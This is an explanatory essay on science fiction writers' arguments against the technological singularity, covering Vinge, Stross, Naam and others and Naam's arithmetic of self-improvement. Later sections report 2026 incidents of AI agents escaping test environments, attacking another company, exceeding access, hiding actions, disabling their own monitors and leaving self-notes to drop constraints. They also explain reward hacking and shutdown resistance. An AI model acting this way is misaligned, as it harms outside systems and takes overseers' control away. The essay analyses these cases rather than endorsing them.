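# Science fiction writers' nonfiction arguments against the technological singularity

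## What is the singularity, and which science fiction writers argued against it?

The technological singularity is a predicted point when machines smarter than people will change the world faster than people can follow or foresee. People who expect it, and usually welcome it, are called singularitarians. A science fiction writer gave the idea its name and much of its early publicity. Since 2004, other science fiction writers have argued in essays and talks that the singularity will not happen, or will not happen the way its believers describe. The main ones are Bruce Sterling, Charles Stross, Ramez Naam, Cory Doctorow and Ted Chiang.

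### From Good to Vinge

The core argument is older than the name. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

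Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own account. He used it again in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983, and the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists no earlier use in print. Vinge (1993) set out the version that people later argued with in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes: computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do the same together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement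 of the human intellect. The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because enthusiasts had already been promising AI within thirty years for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Good did not say how quickly each machine would lead to the next, but Vinge argued that progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and would produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. Animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running those what-ifs at much higher speeds would begin a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

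Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. Sterling, Stross and Naam all dispute this because they think nobody has much reason to build such a machine in the first place. If the singularity were never to happen, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress. The world would then have some very powerful machines, but nothing that ever "woke up".

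As a science fiction writer, Vinge had a particular reason to care about the singularity. In the *Omni* piece he wrote that it already troubled a number of science fiction writers, since anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 1993 he wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, felt "an opaque wall across the future". The writers who later objected were therefore disputing a claim about what they themselves could write.

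### Runaway, horizon and digital minds

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, divided believers into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. A slightly different division fits the science fiction writers' essays better.

"Singularity" sometimes means runaway self-improvement, as in Good's intelligence explosion, where each generation of machines arrives sooner than the last. This use is the closest to mathematics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry explains that a mathematical singularity is a point at which a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Naam called the singularity a divide-by-zero moment in a Gizmodo interview, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*.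 But Vinge (2005) said in a talk to the Accelerating Change conference that nothing has to become infinite and that the rules only have to change profoundly. Researchers now call the mechanism behind such an explosion recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of producing more capable AI, which then does that work better. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases by how much of this work AI has to take over: an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI-driven gains in chip production as well.

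The singularity is also compared to the horizon of a black hole, past which nobody can see. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, and judged that events after their arrival are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Such a horizon does not require runaway growth in intelligence. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an "essential singularity" in history that ever-faster technical progress seemed to be bringing closer, and he apparently had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge quoted him but noted that, in his own view, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity.

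In its weakest sense, the singularity means only the arrival of digital minds. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam complained that popular usage had drifted toward this sense. He traced much of the drift to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books and lectures did more than anyone's to publicise the singularity. Naam fully believes that people can build self-aware machines with human-level reasoning and thinks their arrival would be "a big deal", but he would not call it a singularity.

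It matters which of these a critic has in mind. Sterling's 2004 observation that the world was still intelligible counts against the horizon but not against a runaway, since the world could stay intelligible until the month a runaway begins. Stross's doubts are about human-equivalent AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. They count against a runaway only if it has to pass through such a machine. Stross thinks it does, because he reads Vinge as describing small steps that lead through human equivalence to superintelligence (a machine far beyond people in nearly all intellectual work).

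### Hard and soft takeoff

Believers also disagree about how fast the singularity would happen. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to far beyond it within hours to months, while a soft takeoff takes years to decades. Vinge thought a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors", and that after a soft one people might still be debating when it had begun and ended. His examples included Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a hard takeoff brought about by altered cells rather than computers, and Stross's novel *Accelerando*, a soft one. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

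Naam describes the most extreme form of the hard version, in which each AI builds a smarter successor in less time than the one before, until a generation takes less than a microsecond. He calls this "almost certainly wrong". His argument doesn't rule out a soft takeoff, because self-improvement that slows down or proceeds at a steady rate could still lead to very large changes over thirty years. Stross goes further and rejects both the hard and soft versions.

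### The critics

The first of these writers to argue against the singularity was Sterling, an American novelist and journalist who edited *Mirrorshades* (1986), the anthology that took cyberpunk to a wide readership. In *The Singularity*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, Sterling (2004) called the singularity an end-of-history notion that, like most such notions, was "showing its age". But he also said Vinge had done a great thing, because in science fiction it is "more important to be fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". He was blunter when the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what people should be most worried about. Sterling (2013) answered that they need not worry about the singularity, because "It's just not happening." A commentator excerpted in Edge's *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has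 Jumped the Shark* (2013) suspected him of wanting to start a fight among futurists.

The British writer Charles Stross argued against the singularity because readers of his own novel assumed he believed in it. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* entry, Vinge's singularity has shaped his career more than any other influence. His 2001 story "Lobsters" became the opening of *Accelerando* (2005), which follows human characters through a singularity that ends with the solar system rebuilt as a vast computer. Stross posted *Three arguments against the singularity* on his blog in June 2011 to correct the misreading. In it, he reported getting regular email from people who assumed he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". The extropians were a movement of technological optimists, and Stross had taken part in their online discussions since the early 1990s without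 sharing their beliefs. The misreading still seems to bother him. In a later online comment, posted as cstross, he told readers never to let anyone call the book techno-optimistic or pro-AI, because by its end the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories.

The essay addresses self-improving AI, mind uploading (copying a person's brain into a computer, an idea Stross takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Despite the words "arguments against" in the essay's title, Stross says he cannot prove that there will be no hard takeoff, that uploading will fail, or that we are or are not in a simulation. Each proof would have to show that something highly complex, which almost nobody has attempted, is impossible. He instead offers "some guesses about their likelihood" and concludes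 that it is unwise to live on the assumption that any of this will arrive in his lifetime.

Near the end, Stross states flatly that we will see neither a hard takeoff nor a slow one, nor any other AI-driven exponential outburst, though he also admits that he cannot prove his case. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) repeated the flat statement. The economist Robin Hanson, who had published his own doubts about self-improving AI the same day, quoted the admission in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the admission better reflects what Stross's reasoning can support.

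Naam's readers also assumed he expected a singularity, because his novels *Nexus* and *Crux* feature neural implants and uploaded brains and he taught at Singularity University. Early in 2014 he set out his doubts in a guest post for Stross's blog, "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", and followed it with a second, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye". *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) was a friendly rebuttal. It compared the question to the Drake equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, since both involve a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Stross's view of the evidence is similar, though Hertling reached the opposite conclusion from it.

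Doctorow, a Canadian-born novelist and digital rights campaigner, approached the matter through economics and machine learning. In *Full Employment*, a column for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Doctorow (2020) wrote, "I am an AI skeptic," and said he could see no path from continuous improvements in machine learning to a general AI. In November of that year, he expanded on this point in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (Doctorow, 2020), describing machine learning as a tool for statistical inference.

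Chiang, the American writer whose fiction became the film *Arrival*, disputed Good's argument directly in his *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (2021). The essay's subtitle, reprinted in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), ends with the prediction that the singularity "will probably never come". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang examines the fear that AI programs could design better and better versions of themselves without end.

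These claims differ greatly in strength. Naam expects no singularity "for quite a long time to come", which events in the next few decades could confirm or refute. Chiang's "probably never" is much harder to test, and Sterling's "not happening" described the situation in 2013.

### The machines they had in view

Almost all of this came before the deep-learning AI that people now use. In deep learning, a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a many-layered artificial neural network, a little at a time, until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The method broke through in 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Good had guessed at something like it in 1965, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

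A large language model is a deep-learning system trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Doctorow illustrated machine learning with a phone that learns to suggest "darling" after "hey", and the first stage of training a language model works the same way on a vastly larger scale. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-3, in mid-2020, and introduced the technology to the public with its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, and several agents can split a long job between them.

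| Date | Writer | Piece | State of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | Sterling | "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole" (talk) | Eight years before deep learning's breakthrough |
| June 2011 | Stross | "Three arguments against the singularity" (blog) | A year before the breakthrough |
| January 2013 | Sterling | Answer to Edge's annual question | Months after the breakthrough |
| Early 2014 | Naam | "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" (blog) | Deep learning spreading; no large language models |
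| December 2017 | Stross | "Dude, you broke the future!" (talk) | Deep learning established; GPT-3 over two years away |
| July and November 2020 | Doctorow | Two columns in *Locus* | GPT-3 just released |
| March 2021 | Chiang | "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (essay) | ChatGPT twenty months away |
| June 2026 | Doctorow | Essay in *Jacobin* on how to criticise AI | Agents in wide use |

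Naam's examples of successful AI in 2014 were Google Search, Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that had beaten champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Stross (2018) described deep learning as "unprecedented" and a "flash flood" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of his December 2017 keynote to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He still saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed machines were coming any time soon. The last piece in the table, *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (Doctorow, 2026), is the only one that postdates ChatGPT. It treats the question of whether AI can do your job as unproductive. Doctorow is worried about a financial bubble, which salesmen inflate by persuading bosses to replace workers with systems that cannot do the work.

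## Would anyone want to build a superhuman machine with a will of its own?

Vinge's belief that rivalry makes superhuman machines inevitable assumes that somebody gains by building one. Sterling and Naam argued that nobody would pay for such a machine. Stross argued, and Naam agreed, that customers don't want a machine that does a job for them to have motives of its own. These arguments can succeed even if the machine is possible, as Naam believes it is. He told Gizmodo that most work in AI had nothing to do with building minds of that general kind.

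The essays often conflate three properties that can exist separately. Intelligence is the ability to do intellectual work. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain. Volition is having goals of one's own rather than carrying out someone else's. Naam sometimes uses "sentience" to mean consciousness, as when he predicts that we won't get systems that "truly think and feel", and sometimes to mean volition, as when he imagines a car that refuses to drive into certain neighborhoods. Good's intelligence explosion requires only intelligence, so a machine could drive it while feeling nothing and designing better machines only because its owner told it to. Showing that nobody wants conscious or wilful machines therefore does not rule out the explosion.

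### Who would pay?

Sterling argued in his answer for Edge (2013) that a singularity made no commercial sense. Google had just hired Kurzweil, and Sterling took this as a sign of how tame the idea had become, since its chief evangelist now had "a straight engineering job". He called Google "a firmly commercial enterprise" that was not going to finance an event that ends the human era. "A Singularity has no business model," he wrote. He added that no major power group was interested in provoking one, and that "nobody who matters sees any reason to create one". He also said the symptoms were absent, since computer hardware was not running out of control and machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s.

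Naam explained why a year later. He thought Google Search was almost certainly the most successful and profitable AI in the world. It used AI to rank documents, catch spam and match advertisements, but he argued that none of this work led towards sentience, because sentience would bring the company no advantage. Building a sentient machine would take an "epic research project" of unknown length, with uncapped costs for perhaps decades and "no obvious outcome" at the end. He concluded that very little work on sentient machines was going on.

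That was a fair description of most AI research at the time, but there were exceptions. The largest involved Google, the company Sterling had used as his example. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build general AI. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 with the same goal. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

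The charter's definition mentions work but not sentience, and this is where Naam's argument went wrong. None of the leading AI companies sells sentience or lists it as an aim, so he was right on that narrow point. He also saw that companies could build an excellent AI secretary without sentience, just as they had built chess computers and speech recognition, which people once assumed would need it. He didn't ask whether they might also be able to build an AI researcher without it.

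OpenAI's stated goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the same day, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", which clearly illustrates Vinge's point about rivals.

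Aiming to build an automated researcher isn't quite the same as wanting a singularity, and OpenAI takes care to separate the two. It wrote that good reasons for automating research do not make rapid self-improvement desirable, and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Pachocki, its chief scientist, went further, saying that no laboratory has solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Sterling had expected major power groups to be indifferent, but OpenAI is steering towards something that its own chief scientist thinks the field may be approaching too quickly.

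Investors have put very large sums into AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called this a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI, still private, ended November with revenue running at roughly $50 billion a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, and a source told her that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last almost three years.

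Some of the same figures support Sterling. OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations. It was struggling to raise another $20 billion even after lowering its asking valuation. Investors in Anthropic still worried about a bubble. A company that burns nearly as much cash as its annual revenue has not yet shown that its business model works. OpenAI's figures also come from leaks and use loose definitions of revenue. But Sterling also claimed that nobody who matters would see a reason to try, and investors committed the money before knowing whether the business model works.

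He seems to have gone wrong by looking for somebody who would pay for a singularity, when nobody has to. Businesses pay for help with code and paperwork, and each more capable model sells on its own merits. A laboratory can therefore approach human-level research ability one product at a time, without asking an investor to finance a singularity. There is also clear demand inside the laboratory. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 days for every day of human work. How much this speeds up research is a separate question.

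### Stross's argument, premise by premise

Stross's argument doesn't depend on a shortage of money. Even a rich buyer, he thought, would not order the kind of machine that leads to a singularity. The programmers' website CodeProject carries the full text of his 2011 essay, in which the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Anyone who pursues Vinge's programme reaches superintelligence in small steps, by way of human-equivalent AI.
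2. Human intelligence grew out of human physiology, and it survived evolution only because it helped our ancestors survive.
3. What helped primates survive is not much use to a machine, or to people who have spent time and effort on a machine and want work out of it.
4. Those people will therefore leave out what Stross calls "the annoying bits", such as needing sleep, being lazy or emotionally unstable, and having motivations of its own.
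5. So human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and superintelligence with it.

Stross illustrated the fourth step with everyday examples. He didn't want his self-driving car to argue about where to go, his robot housekeeper to spend its time watching sport on television, or an abandoned software project to sue him for maintenance. Three years later, Naam imagined a self-driving car that might ask for a raise. Both men thought people would want machines that understand language and take hints, and Stross's forecast of "increasingly solicitous machines" follows from this.

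The argument has a problem between its fourth and fifth steps, because "human-equivalent" can mean two things. If a human-equivalent AI is a machine with a human sort of character, then leaving out the laziness and the motives does mean that nobody builds one. But Good's argument only requires a machine that matches people at intellectual work, and a machine with no need for sleep and no moods would easily qualify. It would also make a better research assistant than a moody one, so giving buyers what Stross says they want may bring the intelligence explosion nearer.

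One of the first readers to comment on the essay made much the same complaint, that Stross had dealt only with self-improving AI built on a human template. The reader added that improving an intelligence quickly, with no model to work from and without breaking it, sounded incredibly difficult and maybe impossible. Stross agreed, and said even the human model might not help, because evolution may have fitted the brain so closely to its job, as "the operating system for a shaved plains ape", that nobody can easily tweak it. This is an argument about difficulty rather than demand. It is stronger against plans to copy and then improve a brain than against deep learning, which borrowed the rough idea of a neural network and then developed differently.

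The first step also looks doubtful now. Pachocki points out that a machine need not match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous; "it just needs to surpass enough of them". The automated researcher that OpenAI wants for 2028 could be excellent at running experiments but very bad at many things that people find easy. If such a machine can improve its successors, superintelligence may be built without anyone first building a machine that equals a person in every respect.

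Another early commenter raised a possibility that would have done more damage to Stross's argument if true. Consciousness and volition might be necessary for abilities that buyers do want, such as understanding human language, taking a hint, driving a car or playing chess. The commenter doubted this, since computers could already do half of these things without being conscious. They have since learned to do most of the rest. Nobody had to set out to build a conscious machine to get a chatbot that takes hints, so Stross and Naam judged the market well on consciousness, at least.

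### An AI with its self in someone else

Stross described a perfect servant, an AI whose sense of self is centred on its user. He took the idea from the Canadian science fiction writer Karl Schroeder and used it in his novel *Rule 34*. It assumes that consciousness is a mechanism by which a body keeps a running model of its own internal states. In most people, the model is about the person who has it. But some people with neurological damage attach their sense of identity to an external object, and others are convinced that they are dead although they know their body is walking around. These cases suggest that what a mind takes to be itself is not fixed, so an engineer might be able to build an AI that identifies with its user.

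Such an AI would perceive the user's needs as its own and would have no inner self to compete with them. Stross allowed that it might harm its user by accident, but thought it was no more likely to do so on purpose than people are to turn on themselves. He also thought it was no more likely to try to raise its own intelligence than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride off without you.

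The design protects only the user. A person who identifies completely with somebody else can still lie and steal on that person's behalf. In his remark about the motorcycle, Stross also assumes that any push towards greater intelligence has to come from the machine. If the user is a company that wants an automated AI researcher, an AI that feels the company's needs as its own will work as hard as it can on building its successor. It could still start the intelligence explosion that Stross expected its loyalty to prevent.

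Schroeder had a broader objection to the singularity. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, a guest post on Stross's blog that August, Schroeder (2011) wrote that "consciousness is the passenger, and values are the driver", and that our physical form ultimately determines our values. If so, no amount of intelligence can be the main force that changes the world. He offered this as a rival set of assumptions for people who plan for the future, and admitted that it could all be wrong. The argument is useful because it suggests that a machine's intelligence would matter less than what it values and how it came to value that.

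### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought Stross had hardly disagreed with anyone. Most thoughtful singularity fans, he wrote on Overcoming Bias, would probably accept that designers would make hand-coded AI solicitous and free of human failings where they could. But he argued that we can infer little from AIs' many differences from people about when AIs will appear, how fast they will improve, whether the growth will happen in one place, or how fast the world economy will grow as a result. Hanson complained that Stross had not engaged with these questions, which were the ones in dispute.

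Stross could answer that demand affects timing, since people are slow to build what nobody wants. But that answer only works for human-like AI, and Hanson argues that the singularity doesn't need AI of that kind. A reader who signed himself Simon raised a different objection. He said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with a self tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". This is less of a threat than it sounds while the most capable models cost far more to train than an enthusiast can afford, but the threat grows as costs fall.

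Hanson and Stross both assumed that an engineer would decide which motives go into the machine, and that assumption has aged worse than anything they argued about. Hanson wrote of "hand-coded" AI, and Stross of leaving parts out.

### Goals that nobody ordered

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had already given a reason to doubt that engineers would have the choice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he considered a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If it can reason well enough about its own situation, it will work out that it wins no games while it is off, that it would play less chess if somebody changed its goal, and that more computing power would help. Unless its designers take precautions, the robot will tend to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or alter it, and to acquire resources. These aims follow from its chess goal without anyone programming them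 in, and they would follow from almost any other goal. Researchers now call this instrumental convergence.

The argument works even if the machine has no feelings or rebellious streak. Suppose a machine has a probability *p* of finishing its task while it is running, and no chance once it is off. If it always picks the action that makes success most likely, it will choose to stay on whenever *p* is greater than zero, whatever the task is. So a buyer who orders a machine with a job to do and no will of its own may still get wilful behaviour. How far this applies to a real system depends on how consistently the system works out the consequences of its actions, and present-day AI agents do this much less consistently than Omohundro's robot.

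Deep learning is a second way a machine could end up with a will of its own. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". In one stage of training, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another AI) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers choose the tasks and the grader, but not what the model learns from them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this went wrong at OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his explanation that a grader that fails to notice cheating rewards it, so "such cheats become more likely next time".

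Training can teach a model to cheat even when the grader catches most cheats. Suppose a passing grade earns one point and anything else earns nothing. An honest attempt passes with probability *p*. A cheat would pass with probability *c* if nobody noticed, and the grader notices with probability *d*. Cheating then earns more on average whenever *c*(1 − *d*) is greater than *p*. For a hard task with *p* = 0.1, a cheat with *c* = 0.5, and a grader that catches 60% of cheats, cheating earns 0.2 points on average and honesty earns 0.1. If the task is impossible, *p* is zero, and any cheat that sometimes gets through earns more on average than honest work.

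This fits what the companies have said about their own failures. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic later admitted to similar incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and on problems that drove the agents to cheat because they were very difficult or impossible.

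By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of what researchers call misalignment, in which a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. The cases date from January to October 6, with most in May or June, and OpenAI often found out months later. Broadly, agents got past access restrictions, used resources nobody had given them, or hid what they had done. In many cases the agent was still working on a job a person had set, but had chosen its own way of doing it.

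Two of the cases Forlini describes look uncomfortably human. The model's written reasoning included the question of whether a step was ethical or permitted, and the model then took the step anyway, in one case after reasoning its way to an excuse. Pachocki's explanation involves no hidden purpose. If developers take a model whose reasoning is generally well-meaning and train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its reasoning to permit whatever achieves the objective.

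Only one of the published cases comes close to full volition. During a training run for an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model, the model left notes for its future work, instructing itself to disregard its normal constraints. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, quotes one that included the instruction to "feel no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. The notes read much like the prompts that people share online to talk chatbots out of their rules, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can produce such sentences without having the goal they express. But an instruction that a model leaves for itself can change what it does later, regardless of what produced the instruction.

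OpenAI doesn't claim to know which account is right. On October 20 it described two cases from earlier that month in which agents had switched off or weakened the systems that monitored them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had no "satisfying explanation" and was still trying to determine whether the models had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions should fix overzealousness. But if a model has learned to evade monitoring, correcting it each time it's caught may only teach it to evade better.

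In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter as thezvi, takes the darker view. He treats a model that gets round its restrictions to finish an assigned task as showing an early form of instrumental convergence, which he calls the most classic alignment failure of all. The label fits the behaviour but leaves open whether the model worked out that the restriction stood in its way, as Omohundro's robot would, or repeated a habit that had been rewarded in training. The distinction matters little to the people whose systems the agents broke into.

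Stross was right about what people want. No customer asked for any of this, and OpenAI has spent money and time trying to stop it. But he was wrong to assume that builders would leave out whatever buyers don't want. Buyers do want an agent that keeps working through obstacles for hours without supervision, and that persistence is part of the problem. OpenAI described the model in one of its worst cases as "highly persistent".

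### A reason to want a machine with values

Demand for something like volition is also greater than Stross and Naam allowed. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it is given, and value alignment is whether it holds principles that still guide it when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when somebody is trying to misuse it. Schroeder's user-centred AI would have perfect goal alignment, but Pachocki thinks value alignment is more important in the long run. He wants AI to act with honesty and "love for humanity", and to keep human values whether or not it believes people are watching.

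A machine with a will of its own would have to refuse some orders. Stross didn't want his car to argue with him about where to go, and most passengers would agree. But parents outside a school might be glad of a car that argues when its passenger tells it to speed. The demand for a machine with values comes from the people it could hurt and the company that has to answer for the damage. It is hard to say whether those values would count as the machine's own, since people would have put them there on purpose. Even so, a machine that refuses an instruction on principle is closer to Naam's wayward car than to his obedient search engine.

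So far the training has only partly worked. In the Hugging Face attack, Pachocki writes, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of much else they had been taught. He expects that some agents "will be pursuing their own objectives", and will bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them to get help. In 2011 Stross thought we were at risk of disaster only "if we harbour self-destructive impulses". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that OpenAI announced the intern a day after it had acknowledged another misalignment incident. Pressure from a rival and a deadline is enough to make a company do that, even if it has no self-destructive impulses.

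### Would the ethics stop it?

Stross thought moral objections might halt the work even if buyers did not. If human life has value because people are conscious, anyone about to create a conscious AI has to ask whether it would deserve rights. He asked whether shutting such a program down would be murder, and whether it would be genocide to evolve software towards consciousness with genetic algorithms, which breed programs over many generations and discard the failures. He called these questions "huge show-stoppers". Governments already tightly regulate destructive research on human embryos, and he thought society might also restrict destructive research on borderline minds, for fear that it would lead to inhumane treatment of people.

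Naam made the same case from the investor's side, arguing that a sentient AI might ask for privacy, freedom or the vote. He asked what investor or academic institution would want to deal with that, and predicted that such issues would slow research "tremendously".

At least one company, Anthropic, took up these questions. It announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025. That August it gave two of them the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. In November it committed to preserving the models it retires instead of deleting them, which partly answers Stross's question about shutting a program down. Its constitution, published in January 2026, explains how its models should behave and why, and describes their moral status as deeply uncertain. These steps did not visibly slow the company, which went on to the record share offering ten months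 later.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In August 2025 he argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would come to believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights. He wanted AI that serves people without appearing to be a person, which is nearly what Stross had predicted buyers would want.

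American state legislatures have mostly moved to deny AI legal personhood before the question has practical consequences. A 2024 Utah law forbids state bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and owning property. If laws like these spread, they would address Stross's concern that an abandoned software project could sue him for maintenance. They do not settle whether a machine can suffer, and they do not limit research.

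Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how a real restriction might work. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it confined its Astra models to more secure research environments because of their possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. The motive was security, and a rule made for the models' welfare might work differently. But if it covered only some models, researchers would have the same reason to move computing power to the others.

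Stross and Naam were writing about AI that is actually conscious. Nobody can reliably tell whether an AI is conscious, so their forecast has not been tested. It could still come true if scientists found good evidence of consciousness in a machine, or if, without such evidence, enough people came to believe that machines that only seem conscious really are. Suleyman worries about the second outcome.

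## Does a machine that improves itself run away?

Naam thought that a machine able to do AI research would improve itself for a few rounds, after which its progress would slow almost to a halt. He sketched the argument in the first of his 2014 posts and developed it in the second, using graphs made by Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog. His argument is quantitative, so readers can check how much it depends on each assumption.

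### Naam's arithmetic

Naam defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development. He gave the whole team that builds the first machine an intelligence of 1, and supposed it could build a machine of intelligence 2. If a mind twice as intelligent were twice as hard to create, that machine could build one of intelligence 4, which could build one of 8, and so on without limit. But Naam thought difficulty would grow faster than intelligence, because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly".

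Say that the difficulty of building a mind of intelligence *x* grows as *x*^*p*. A mind of intelligence *I* does *I* times as much work as the team in the same period. The best mind it can build, *N*, therefore satisfies *N*^*p* = *I* × 2^*p*, and taking the *p*-th root gives:

*N* = 2 × *I*^(1/*p*)

Naam's main example was *p* = 2, where a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to build. If the team's intelligence is 1, the machines have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching a limit of 4. Naam called this "Not a takeoff." The second machine is 41% more intelligent than the first, but the fifth is only 4% more intelligent than the fourth.

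In the version he first published, the machine of intelligence 2 could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, because he had divided by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying. Readers objected, and he corrected the figure in the copy on his website. The mistake mattered because it turned diminishing returns into negative ones. There is no point in a machine building a less intelligent successor when it could copy itself. Under the corrected figures every generation is an improvement, so the argument depends on how quickly the improvements shrink.

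### How high is the ceiling?

Progress stops when a mind can build only its own equal. Setting *N* equal to *I* in the formula gives *I*^(1 − 1/*p*) = 2, so the ceiling is 2^(*p*/(*p* − 1)). It changes enormously as *p* gets close to 1:

| *p* | Gain from first machine to second | Intelligence of tenth machine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 41% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 7.7 | 8 |
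| 1.1 | 88% | 108 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,024 | None |

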